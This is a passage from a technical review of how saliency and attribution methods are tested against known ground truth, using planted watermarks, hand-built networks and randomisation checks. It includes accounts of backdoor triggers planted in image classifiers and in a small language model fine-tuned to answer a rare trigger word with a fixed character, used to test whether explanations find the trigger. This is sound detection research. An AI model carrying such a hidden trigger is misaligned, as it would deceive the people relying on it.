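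They also allow for networks that use the absence of a feature. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom. A network could look only at the top edge and choose the second class whenever it finds no watermark there. Highlighting the empty top edge would then be correct, so the ground-truth region has to include both edges. They criticise BAM for not accounting for this possibility.

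For the main image test, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar birds with $r = 0.5$. Each network's images had one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. They evaluated the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy. No method consistently put nearly all its score on the altered region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% there when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random map. Methods often found a watermark more easily than its absence. SHAP also did better when the watermark was easier to see, although people most need help with artefacts they would otherwise miss.

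The required 100% seems fair for a watermark but may be too strict for some of the other alterations. A network might recognise a brightened patch by comparing it with its surroundings. The surroundings alone carry no information about the label, but they would still affect the output, so a faithful map could assign them some importance.

Zhou and colleagues also varied $r$ to see whether the maps changed with the usefulness of the birds. They used Shapley values to work out a reasonable range, treating the watermark and the bird as two players and accuracy as the payoff. If $r = 0.8$ and the network is perfect, accuracy is 0.5 with neither feature, at most 0.8 with the bird alone and 1 with the watermark. Adding the watermark first raises accuracy by 0.5, and adding it second raises accuracy by at least 0.2. The watermark's average contribution is therefore at least 0.35, or 70% of the total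 gain of 0.5. For watermarks, SHAP's scores fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but for other alterations even SHAP showed no such trend. The missing trend is less worrying than the results for $r = 0.5$, because a share of the credit for accuracy across a dataset differs from a share of the score for one image.

Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to text. They gave random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Their network reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. It also had an attention mechanism, which weights each word when combining the words into a summary, and people often treat these weights as importance scores. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the weight. One likely reason is that the network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies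 the weights, so the weight on a noun may partly reflect the article in front of it.

In a harder version, the articles depended on the label in only one half of each review, and the other half had a randomly chosen article. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, while the useless ones received 12.6%. The attention weights also varied a lot between training runs, even though every run exceeded 97% accuracy.

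Zhou and colleagues had better results with rationale models, which first select a few words and then classify the review using only those words. In the first version of the test, almost all of these models selected the articles nearly perfectly. In the harder version, they also selected useless articles, especially when trained by reinforcement learning. The classifier can use only the selected words, but it may not use all of them.

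### Networks that combine several objects

A watermark is one feature in one place, but a network might rely on several objects, such as a player and a glove, to identify a baseball bat. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) compared reliance on one object with reliance on several. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses small black images that can contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, all at random positions. Kim and colleagues labelled the 12 possible combinations of objects according to seven rules.

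Under the two simple rules, the label depends on a single object, either the large box or the letter. The other five rules are complex. One requires both boxes. Another is conditional: if the large box is present, the label depends on whether the small box is also present, and otherwise it depends on the letter. Kim and colleagues trained a network on each rule and measured its accuracy separately on new images of each combination. The lowest accuracy was 90%, and most were close to 100%. Some combinations differ by only one object, so this check can show whether that object changes the network's answer.

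A method succeeds if more than half of the map's total score falls on the relevant objects. With the simple rules, most methods met this threshold on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. The gradient had done well on two of BAM's scores, but those compare the same region in two maps, so speckle elsewhere has little effect on them. In SMERF, speckle outside the relevant objects lowers the share of the score that falls on them. Even the better methods gave less of their score to the relevant object when an irrelevant one was also visible.

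With the complex rules, every method did worse on average. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT barely reached one half, and Grad-CAM and Deep SHAP fell further. Integrated gradients, one of the best methods, highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule the network was following.

Some of this might only reflect different definitions of importance. Consider the conditional rule for an image with the large box and the letter B but no small box. The label is 0, and the ground truth is the large box alone, because changing the letter makes no difference while the box is there. Of the 15 method variants, 13 did worst on this combination, and most gave the letter more credit than the box. Shapley values would also give the letter some credit, because without the box it does affect the output. If the output for an empty image is $u$, between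 0 and 1, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_{\text{letter}} = \frac{1-u}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{box}} = -\frac{1+u}{2}.$$

A different definition could justify giving the letter some credit, but Shapley values do not justify giving it more than the box, because the letter's score is never larger in magnitude than the box's.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. On the hardest combination, every method scored far below one half, even for the simple rules. They attribute the lower scores to noise from the background. These results make it unlikely that the plain black images caused the failures.

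### Planted triggers

An attacker can plant a feature by training a network to output a chosen class whenever a certain pattern, called a trigger, appears in the image. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues tested whether 16 saliency methods could find such triggers. They inserted trigger patches into 100 images and compared each saliency map with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. They used an edge detector as a baseline, which finds outlines in the image without any information about the network.

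Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The gradient, LIME and a few others beat it on average, but not by much. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and measures the change in output, so it is well suited to finding a trigger that is a small patch. Casper and colleagues warn that it is known to work poorly on features that are very small, very large or spread over several places.

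Casper also compared the methods with a completely blank map, and again only occlusion was consistently better. This is weaker evidence against the other methods than it seems, because the measure, the average difference between the map and the mask, penalizes any map with a little colour in the background. Suppose the trigger covers 4% of the image, and a map has a value of 0.5 on the trigger and 0.05 everywhere else. The average error is $0.04 \times 0.5 + 0.96 \times 0.05 = 0.068$, while a blank map has an error of only 0.04, even though a person could easily find the trigger with the first map and couldn't find it with the blank one. The comparison with the edge detector is more informative, since an edge detector also marks pixels all over the image.

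How methods rank depends heavily on how their maps are scored. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also uses networks with planted triggers, but scores a map by how much it helps to lower the probability of the attacker's class and restore the probability of the original class. On that measure, gradient-based methods and methods that integrate gradients did best and were the most stable. The two results are compatible because a map can highlight the pixels that matter most to the output without matching the outline of the trigger.

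### Equally accurate networks can use different features

Most of these tests infer what a network uses partly from its accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue in *AttributionLab* (2023) that this inference is unsafe because many networks that use different features can be equally accurate on the same data. A network that recognises squares perfectly might use the whole square, its straight sides or only its corners. If it uses only the corners, a map that highlights only the corners is correct, but a test that requires the whole square to be highlighted will mark the map wrong.

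Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a training set of just two images. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge, and the other has a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The trained network classified both images correctly, even when shown only the objects near the edges. When shown only the central objects, its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. They conclude that the network completely ignored the centre, even though the designer of the data might have counted both objects as ground truth.

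The result shows that full accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network can use every planted feature on its own. It doesn't quite show that the network ignored the centre. Suppose the network chooses the round class whenever

$$2e + c + 1.5 > 0,$$

where $e$ stands for the edge object and $c$ for the central one, each being 1 if round, −1 if rectangular and 0 if missing. This network gets both full images and both edge-only images right, and it assigns both centre-only images to the round class. Its accuracies are 100%, 100% and 50%, just as in the experiment, although the central object affects every score.

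Two training images are also an extreme case, but Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in a more realistic one. An earlier benchmark had paired dogs and birds with perfectly matching backgrounds and relied on the assumption that the network would use only the background. A network they trained on that dataset was highly accurate with the animal and background together, but also with either one alone, which testing on the full images could not have revealed.

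The objection affects some pass conditions much more than others. If the labels are random and the network predicts them almost perfectly, it must be using something about the watermark, even if only one letter. A map that highlights only that letter puts all its score inside the right region and passes the test of Zhou and colleagues. The same map would lose marks under Casper's measure for each trigger pixel outside that letter.

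### Checking what the network learned

One way to test whether a network needs a planted feature is to remove the feature and measure accuracy, as Yang and Kim did. If accuracy stays high, the network did not need the feature. A drop is harder to interpret, because the altered images may simply be unlike the training images. SMERF largely avoids this problem, since its training data include images with and without each object.

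Removing one feature at a time can miss what a network relies on, though, so the experimenter has to test combinations. In the dataset of dogs and birds, removing only the animal or only the background did little harm, but the network must have been using at least one of them. SMERF needs only 12 combinations for its three objects, but ten features that can each be present or absent would need 1,024.

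A second reply is to stop guessing what the network ought to have learned and to measure the ground truth on the trained network itself. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues do this for black-and-white images, time series and tables. For each part $S_j$ of an input, they calculate

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

the change in output when that part is removed. Their images are silhouettes of computer-generated birds with parts such as a beak, a tail and wings. Because the birds are synthetic, it is possible to remove a wing cleanly and show exactly what was behind it. Birds with missing parts also appear in the training data, so the network is used to them.

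The ground truth then no longer depends on the network being accurate, because the effect of removing a part is as well defined for a poor model as for a good one. The time-series model could still be used even though its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was only 0.63. Zhou and colleagues, in contrast, had to set aside the 30% of their networks that did not exceed 95% accuracy.

The results were generally poor. A result of 1 means that the map distributes its score exactly as the ground truth does. For the silhouettes, the best methods were DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which both reached 0.38. For time series, the best was RISE, which masks random parts of the input, with 0.52. The gradient did far better on tabular data, where it reached 0.98, compared with 0.64 for integrated gradients.

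The definition of the ground truth largely explains that last result. Each feature in the table has evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and "removing" a feature means lowering it by a single step of 0.01. The change in output is therefore approximately 0.01 times the gradient. This means the test measures the local slope, which the gradient method calculates, whereas integrated gradients measures the change from a baseline of zero.

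The labels in the table depend on whether the following sum exceeds 0.6:

$$0.5\sin\tfrac{\pi x_1}{2} + 0.25\sin\tfrac{\pi x_2}{2} + 0.125\sin\tfrac{\pi x_3}{2}.$$

At the input $(1, 0.5, 0.5)$, the first term provides about 65% of the total. But the sine curve is almost flat there, so lowering $x_1$ by one step barely changes the sum, and the one-step rule would give $x_1$ only about 1.5% of the credit. Both percentages are reasonable measures of different things, namely how much the term adds to the sum and how much a one-step change in $x_1$ affects it.

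Removing one part at a time also misses features that can substitute for each other. If either the wings or the tail is enough for the network to recognise a species, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero. Zhou and colleagues criticise deletion tests for the same reason. Measuring the network's responses addresses the objection that it may have learned something unexpected, but the experimenter still has to decide what counts as removal and how to divide credit among the parts.

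Some recent tests still skip this step. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and took every pixel of the shape as ground truth. They consider this reasonable because the backgrounds are unrelated to the classes and their networks reach about 99% accuracy. That is good reason to believe that the networks don't rely on the background, but it doesn't show that they use the whole shape, since a network could distinguish triangles from squares by their corners.

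The assumption may affect the conclusions of Domeniconi and colleagues, who used the shapes to compare metrics for judging saliency maps. Their own metric, ARCC, agreed with the ground truth better than any other. They repeated the comparison on colour images of computer-generated birds, where the ground truth comes partly from removing parts of the bird and measuring the model's response. There ARCC did about as well as ROAD, a deletion metric that is one of its components.

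Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, takes the ground truth for tabular data from the formula that generated the labels. Each dataset has 20 features, but only five or six affect the label, and a method's score drops if it assigns importance to the others. Katakam scores only correctly classified examples, reasoning that a network may use other features when it makes a mistake. But a network can also reach a correct answer by using the wrong features.

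There is some reason to suspect that these networks relied on the irrelevant features. On the two nonlinear datasets, they classified about 84% to 85% of test examples correctly but 100% of training examples, even though random noise had changed some of the training labels. They must therefore have fitted the noise, and they could have used the irrelevant features to do so. If they did, a faithful map would give those features some credit and score lower for it. Katakam's own method filters out directions in which the gradient is usually small, and it gave the irrelevant features less credit than any other method on all three datasets. Without a check on what the networks used, it is impossible to tell how much of that difference comes from greater accuracy and how much from the filter hiding real reliance on those features.

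## Setting a network's weights by hand

Nobody can say for certain whether Katakam's networks used the irrelevant features, because the networks learned their weights in training. An experimenter who sets every weight herself knows which features the network uses, because she can trace how each input affects the output. She can also predict the output for any input, including inputs unlike anything in a training set. Zhang and colleagues built such networks for images, and Lee and colleagues built smaller ones for tables of numbers.

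### A network that counts colours

The main network in AttributionLab identifies the most common colour in an image other than the background colour. Each image has a nearly black background, with an RGB value of (20, 20, 20), and four patches of different colours. About half the pixels in each patch, chosen at random, have the background colour.

The smallest component recognises a single whole number. It relies on a circuit that outputs 1 if a whole number $x$ is greater than $i$, and 0 otherwise:

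$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big).$$

For $x = 8$ and $i = 5$, the inner terms are 3 and 2, and their difference is 1. A number equals $N$ if it is greater than $N-1$ but not greater than $N$, so two of these circuits can recognise it:

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

A detector for 5 computes $0-0$ for an input of 4, $1-0$ for 5 and $1-1$ for 6, so it outputs 1 only for 5.

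A colour is three whole numbers between 0 and 255. The colour detector adds up three number detectors and subtracts 2:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big).$$

If the target is the orange (255, 127, 0), a pixel of exactly that colour gives $3 - 2 = 1$. A pixel of (255, 127, 1) matches only two of the three values and gives 0.

Convolutional layers then count the pixels of each colour. The simplest version gives every pixel a weight of 1 and adds up the results block by block. Since a trained network is unlikely to have such uniform weights, Zhang and colleagues also built a version from pairs of layers. One layer gives a pixel several different weights, say 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the next combines the results so that the pixel still counts once. The four counts are the raw class scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

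The ground truth follows from this design. Pixels of the most common colour get 1, because they raise that colour's probability. Pixels of the other three colours get −1 and background pixels get 0.

A trained network may behave erratically on images unlike its training data, and Zhang and colleagues imitate this with extra channels. Each one computes

$$R(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \sum_i C_i(r,g,b)\Big),$$

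where the sum covers the four target colours and the background. The result is 0 for a familiar colour and 1 for any other. Random weights connect these channels to the counting layers, so a pixel of an unfamiliar colour can change the counts in arbitrary ways. On ordinary images the channels do nothing.

### Which methods failed

Zhang and colleagues scored each map from 0 to 1 according to how well it covered the relevant pixels and avoided the others, with a pass mark of 0.5. Integrated gradients failed with the usual default baseline of (0, 0, 0), but passed with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20). Occlusion also needed the true background to pass. Both colours look black to a person, but (0, 0, 0) is unfamiliar to the network and activates the erratic channels, so the change in output no longer measures the effect of removing a coloured pixel. The choice of baseline caused the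 failure, rather than the formula. With an ordinary trained network, it would be much harder to tell whether the baseline or the formula was at fault, because nobody knows the right baseline.

DeepSHAP, the layer-by-layer approximation of Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed when the check ignored sign but failed when positive and negative pixels were checked separately. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it does not effectively show the direction of an effect. However, they ran it with the (0, 0, 0) baseline. They report a run with the true baseline for integrated gradients but not for DeepSHAP, so the baseline may also explain DeepSHAP's wrong signs.

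LIME's result depended on the algorithm that divided the image into patches. LIME gives all the pixels in a patch the same score, so it can't be accurate if a patch contains colours with opposite effects. It failed with one older algorithm, passed narrowly with another, and passed by a wider margin with Segment Anything, a neural network that outlines objects.

Grad-CAM, ExPerturb and IBA show only positive effects and produce coarse maps, so Zhang and colleagues compared those maps with only the positive pixels of the ground truth, after blurring it. All three methods passed, and IBA, which restricts the information passing through a hidden layer, did best. Grad-CAM covered most of the right pixels but also highlighted neighbouring ones. ExPerturb, which searches for a mask over the image, included many irrelevant pixels.

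The ground truth for negative pixels is more debatable. Suppose the four counts are 300, 290, 100 and 50. The softmax gives the first colour a probability of about 0.99995, and removing every pixel of the third colour would make no measurable difference, but the ground truth gives those pixels −1, the same as pixels of the close runner-up. For occlusion, Zhang and colleagues measured the change in the raw score instead of the probability. The raw score for orange is the number of orange pixels, so a correct occlusion map would give the other colours zero, and the test would count those zeros as errors.

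Rankings also changed from one hand-built network to another. A second network counts the white pixels in a black-and-white image and outputs the remainder after division by 30, so 100 white pixels give 10. Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP were nearly perfect on this network, partly because the true background is 0. IBA ranked second of eight methods on the colour network's positive pixels but last on the second network's white pixels, ahead of only random and constant maps. Zhang and colleagues suggest that IBA's objective suits classification better than this task.

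### Perturbation tests on a known network

Because the right answer is known, the colour network can also be used to check whether perturbation tests rank saliency methods correctly. Zhang and colleagues tried the deletion metric and two related metrics, insertion and Sensitivity-N. Insertion adds pixels back to a blank image and measures how the output recovers. Sensitivity-N changes random sets of $N$ pixels and correlates the change in output with the sum of those pixels' saliency scores. All three metrics replace pixels with (0, 0, 0), which activates the erratic channels.

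They report how well each test's ranking of eight methods agreed with the ground-truth ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They then repeated the comparison in a setting they describe as free of the erratic behaviour. The ranks they publish for the individual methods do not reproduce the reported correlations, so the table also shows the correlations calculated from those ranks with the standard formula.

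| Setting | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic, as reported | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Not erratic, as reported | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Erratic, from published ranks | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Not erratic, from published ranks | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

Both versions suggest that erratic behaviour makes the tests less reliable, but the comparison is imperfect. The ground-truth ranking used only the positive pixels in the erratic setting and all relevant pixels in the other. Deletion ranked the eight methods in the same order in both settings, so its correlation changed only because the ground-truth ranking did. According to the appendix, the colour detector in the supposedly clean setting also still had its extra channels.

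On the white-pixel network, the correlations ranged from 0.94 to 1.00. But Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the tests, because changes in a remainder can cancel out. The adapted insertion and deletion tests count how many of the altered pixels were white, which is the ground truth itself, so close agreement was almost guaranteed.

The mechanism is still convincing because the wiring shows exactly how an unfamiliar colour disturbs the output. It is uncertain how much this distorts rankings in practice.

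### One behaviour per model

AttributionLab puts a whole image classifier under test at once. The tabular models in XAI-Units are much smaller, and each is built around one kind of behaviour:

| Model | Behaviour | How Lee and colleagues score a map |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Each feature contributes separately | Mean squared error against exact scores |
| Conflict | A yes/no feature cancels another feature | Mean squared error against exact scores |
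| Interaction | A yes/no feature changes another feature's weight | Mean squared error against exact scores |
| Pertinent negative | A value of zero changes the output | Mean squared error against exact scores |
| AND, OR | A logical rule combines true and false inputs | Mean squared error against exact scores |
| Uncertainty | Some features raise every class's raw score equally | Mean squared score given to those features |
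| Shattered gradient | The slope jumps while the output barely changes | Largest change in the map after a small change in the input |

Lee and colleagues ran seven methods on 1,000 test examples per model, with ten features each, or twenty for the conflict model. They repeated everything five times with different random weights. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers of 100 units to imitate each hand-built model. In the following selection of average errors, the hand-built result comes first and the trained one second:

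| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | Pertinent negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 11.899 / 0.953 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.345 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.000 / 0.301 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.000 / 0.218 |

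Any method should pass the weighted-sum check, and all seven did, with errors of at most 0.006 even on the trained networks.

Input times gradient failed badly when a zero value mattered. For example, take the one-feature model $f(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 10h)$, which is 1 when $h = 0$ and 0 when $h = 1$. At $h = 1$ the ReLU is off and the gradient is zero, so input times gradient assigns zero to $h$, but the ground truth is $f(1) - f(0) = -1$. Integrated gradients gives the correct value because the gradient is −10 over the first tenth of the path. When the feature is 0, the benchmark's formula and input times gradient both assign it zero, so the errors must come from cases where the feature is 1, even though zero is the value that matters.

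On the hand-built models, Shapley value sampling did better than integrated gradients on conflicts and worse on interactions. As the temperature model showed, the removal orders in the ground truth favour different methods in the two cases, so these results don't establish that one method is better at explaining conflicts and the other at explaining interactions.

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to the outputs for many subsets of the features. Its poor results, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the linear model, more likely came from using too few of the roughly one million subsets of twenty features. The fit is weighted so that it recovers the exact Shapley values of any function, linear or not, if it uses every subset. Shapley value sampling, which estimates the same quantity, had about one eighth of the error on conflicts.

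### Why training reduced the error on conflicts

Lee and colleagues expected larger errors on the trained networks, because those networks only approximate the functions that define the ground truth. But on conflicts, the error of integrated gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060. They suggest that the hand-built model pushes a hidden unit's gradient to zero, which hides both features, while a trained network probably spreads the conflict over several units, some of which still pass a signal back. They call this speculation and didn't examine the units.

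A small calculation makes the explanation plausible. The temperature model was $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10c)$, and integrated gradients gave both features zero at the input (3, 1). Now consider

$$g(x,c) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 10c - 10).$$

Like the original, $g$ equals $x$ without the drug and 0 with it, for any $x$ from 0 to 10. But the first unit is now active along the whole path from the baseline, and the second becomes active only after 10/13 of that path. Integrated gradients therefore gives about 2.31 for $x$ and −2.31 for $c$, which reduces the error against the benchmark's answer of (3, −3) from 9 to about 0.48.

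The two models agree for every real patient, who either has or hasn't taken the drug. They differ only when the drug input is a fraction, which never happens for a real patient but does happen along the path that integrated gradients uses. So the 0.175 applies to integrated gradients combined with one way of building a conflict into a network. Another hand-built network could have given a much better result.

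### A fault in a widely used library

The most useful result came from the uncertainty model. Six of the seven methods gave the irrelevant features zero, but DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9, with a standard deviation of 80.5 across the five trials. Nothing in DeepLIFT's design explains this, so Lee and colleagues looked at their software, Captum, an open-source library from Meta that implements many saliency methods.

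*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the DeepLIFT paper, recommends explaining the raw class scores instead of the softmax probabilities. Probabilities flatten out near 1, so stronger evidence doesn't always get a higher score. But the raw score for one class doesn't depend on the scores for the others, as its probability does. The paper therefore subtracts each feature's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to the class being explained. If a feature adds 4 to each of three classes, its corrected score is zero. If another feature adds 3 to the first class and nothing to the other two, its average is 1 and its corrected score for the first class is 2. An earlier version, *Not Just a Black Box*, proves that the subtraction leaves the probabilities unchanged.

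Captum did the reverse, applying the correction when a user explained the probabilities and omitting it when a user explained the raw scores. When Lee and colleagues switched to the raw scores, the error fell to 0.991, and when they then added the correction, it fell to zero. An error of 0.991 isn't necessarily a fault, because these features do affect the raw scores.

Of these experiments, this one is the most like a software unit test. It had a written specification, a case with a known answer, a failure that pointed to one part of the code, and a correction that removed the failure. Setting the weights by hand also mattered, because DeepLIFT's error on the trained counterpart of the model was only 0.002, similar to the other methods. A test on the trained network alone would probably have missed the problem.

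Captum's current code no longer applies the correction to softmax outputs. That alone doesn't show that DeepLIFT now passes, because the specification also requires the correction for raw scores. Rerunning the unit test on the current release would show whether it does.

Similar faults are likely elsewhere. A Captum user reported that the format of the data passed to DeepLIFT's internal functions changed between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0, but the function for max pooling, a common layer in image networks, was not updated and so used only the first entry of the data. DeepLIFT is especially prone to such errors because, as tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* explains, the software has to replace the ordinary gradient at every non-linear operation, and it usually finds those operations in a hand-written list. An easy way to check the list would be to build a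 small network for each kind of layer and compare the software's scores with scores worked out on paper.

### Image and language tests with trained models

XAI-Units also includes image and text tests, but their models are trained, so it is less certain what they rely on. The images show geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In the balanced set, every shape appears equally often on every background. In the imbalanced set, some shapes appear more often on particular backgrounds, so the background helps predict the shape. The score is the share of the saliency map's total that falls on the shape or within three pixels of it.

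For a convolutional network, the three methods tested put 94% to 96% of the score on the shape with balanced data, and 50% to 53% with imbalanced data. The second network had learned to use the background, so the lower figures don't mean the methods failed. A method that still put 95% on the shape would be more worrying. The drop between the two networks is therefore better evidence than either figure alone. However, nobody measured how much each network relied on the background, so we can't tell whether 50% was the right amount.

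The same uncertainty applies to the vision transformer, a type of network that can combine information from distant parts of an image in a single step. With balanced data, the methods put only 68% to 71% of the score on the shape. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer attends more freely to irrelevant regions. But the methods might equally be less accurate on transformers, and this kind of score can't distinguish between the two explanations.

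For text, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model Meta released in 2024, to respond to the rare word "Bumfuzzle" with a single Chinese character and to answer normally otherwise. The score is essentially the trigger word's share of the positive credit. They made two versions and trained one more aggressively to respond to the trigger, which made it lose much of its general ability.

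| Method | Ordinary version | More aggressive version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Lee and colleagues don't explain the gap beyond the difference in training, but the way feature ablation works suggests a reason. The method removes one piece of the prompt at a time and measures the change in the output. The aggressive version's score of 1.000 means that removing anything except the trigger never made the response less likely. In the ordinary version, other words evidently mattered too. If removing the trigger lowered the output by 10, and removing each of 200 other words lowered it by 0.6, the trigger's share of the total drop would be $10/130$, or about 0.077, even though it mattered far more than any other word.

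An explanation that scores low on the ordinary version may therefore still be accurate. The assumption that all the credit belongs to the trigger seems to hold only for the aggressive version, so its results are more informative. Integrated gradients scored only 0.040 there. Lee and colleagues point out that the method's path between the numerical representations of two words passes through points that correspond to no word, and the model's behaviour at those points may have little to do with its behaviour on text.

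### How far the results carry over to learned networks

One objection to hand-built networks is that nobody uses them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs do not fully resemble trained ones, although they took care over the architecture. One has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, while a small standard image network has 10 layers and 1.2 million. Networks of similar size can still behave differently. The orange detector responds to exactly one of about 16.8 million possible colours, but a classifier trained on photographs would probably treat neighbouring shades as related.

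The shape of the detector's response affects methods that depend on gradients. On the straight line from the background to orange, the detector stays at zero until the last 1/362 of the way, then rises to 1. Integrated gradients registers the colour only if it samples that short stretch. At orange itself the slope is 1 on one side and −1 on the other, so the reported gradient depends on a software convention. A method may therefore do poorly because of features of the circuit that training would rarely produce.

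Lee and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that only synthetic models are guaranteed to match the intended behaviour, that conflicts and interactions also occur in real applications, and that the trained networks allow a comparison. The first claim is too strong, since Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measured a ground truth on networks they had trained. The second is more convincing, but a network in a real application may implement a conflict differently from the one in the benchmark, and the calculation with $g$ shows how much the implementation can matter.

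Zhang and colleagues rely on the narrower claim that a method advertised as working on any network of a certain type should also work on theirs. In maps for VGG16, a standard network trained on photographs, they found that DeepSHAP again gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, and that integrated gradients again highlighted different objects when the baseline changed. This suggests that the behaviour is not limited to the hand-built network. It is harder to say whether the behaviour is wrong on VGG16, because the correct scores are unknown.

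The objection applies much more strongly to rankings of methods than to individual faults. The DeepLIFT error was in the software, so it would have been an error whichever network it was found on. But on conflicts, Shapley value sampling had a much lower error than integrated gradients on the hand-built models (0.055 against 0.175) and a slightly higher one on the trained models (0.068 against 0.060). Choosing between the two methods based on the hand-built result would have given no advantage on the trained networks.

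## Checking how a map changes when the model or the input is altered

Results on hand-built networks may not carry over to the trained network that someone wants to explain, so tests that run directly on that network would help. An experimenter who doesn't know the correct map may still know whether the map should change. If she replaces the learned weights with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise anything, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the network had learned. If she alters the input and adjusts the network so that its outputs stay the same, the map should arguably stay the same too.

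### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced learned weights with random ones in Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and in smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In their *cascading* check, they randomised the layer nearest the output and computed a new map for the same image. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

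The checks compare each new map with the original using three measures. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the pixels from lowest to highest score, and is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and is 1 for identical maps. HOG similarity compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

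The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as random weights replaced the learned ones. Guided backpropagation failed, as did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues report that neither method's map changed, however much of the network they randomised.

Integrated gradients and input times gradient were harder to classify. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several steps. The rank correlation stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero almost at once when they kept the signs.

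For example, suppose an image has four background pixels with a value of 0 and four ink pixels with a value of 1. The gradients at the ink pixels are 4, −3, 2 and −1 in the trained network, and 3, 1, −4 and −2 in the randomised one. Input times gradient gives the background pixels a score of zero for any network, because their values are zero. The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.03 when signs are kept and 0.86 when they are ignored. All of the apparent agreement comes from the background.

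*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients passes the randomization check if the signs of its attributions are kept. That seems the fairer test, since a pixel that raised the class score before randomization may lower it afterward. But software often displays only the size of each pixel's attribution, so someone looking at the heatmap could easily miss the change.

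### Shuffling the labels

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but could do no better than guessing on new images. The researchers compared the maps from these networks with those from networks trained on the correct labels. If shuffling all the diagnoses in the training data left the map of a CT scan unchanged, the map could not show how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

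The results were similar to those for random weights. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Many signs changed in the integrated gradients and input times gradient maps, but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for explanations of a network that had learned to read digits.

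### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector uses no network, so changing the weights or labels can't affect its output. Adebayo and colleagues placed this output beside the saliency maps for three photographs. The maps most similar to it by SSIM came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the same methods that failed the randomisation checks.

They also show how a network can produce edges in a saliency map without having learned anything. They slide one 3 × 3 filter over a greyscale image, apply a ReLU at each position and add up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform region, the same ones are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, different ones are active, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

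### When a correct map should barely change

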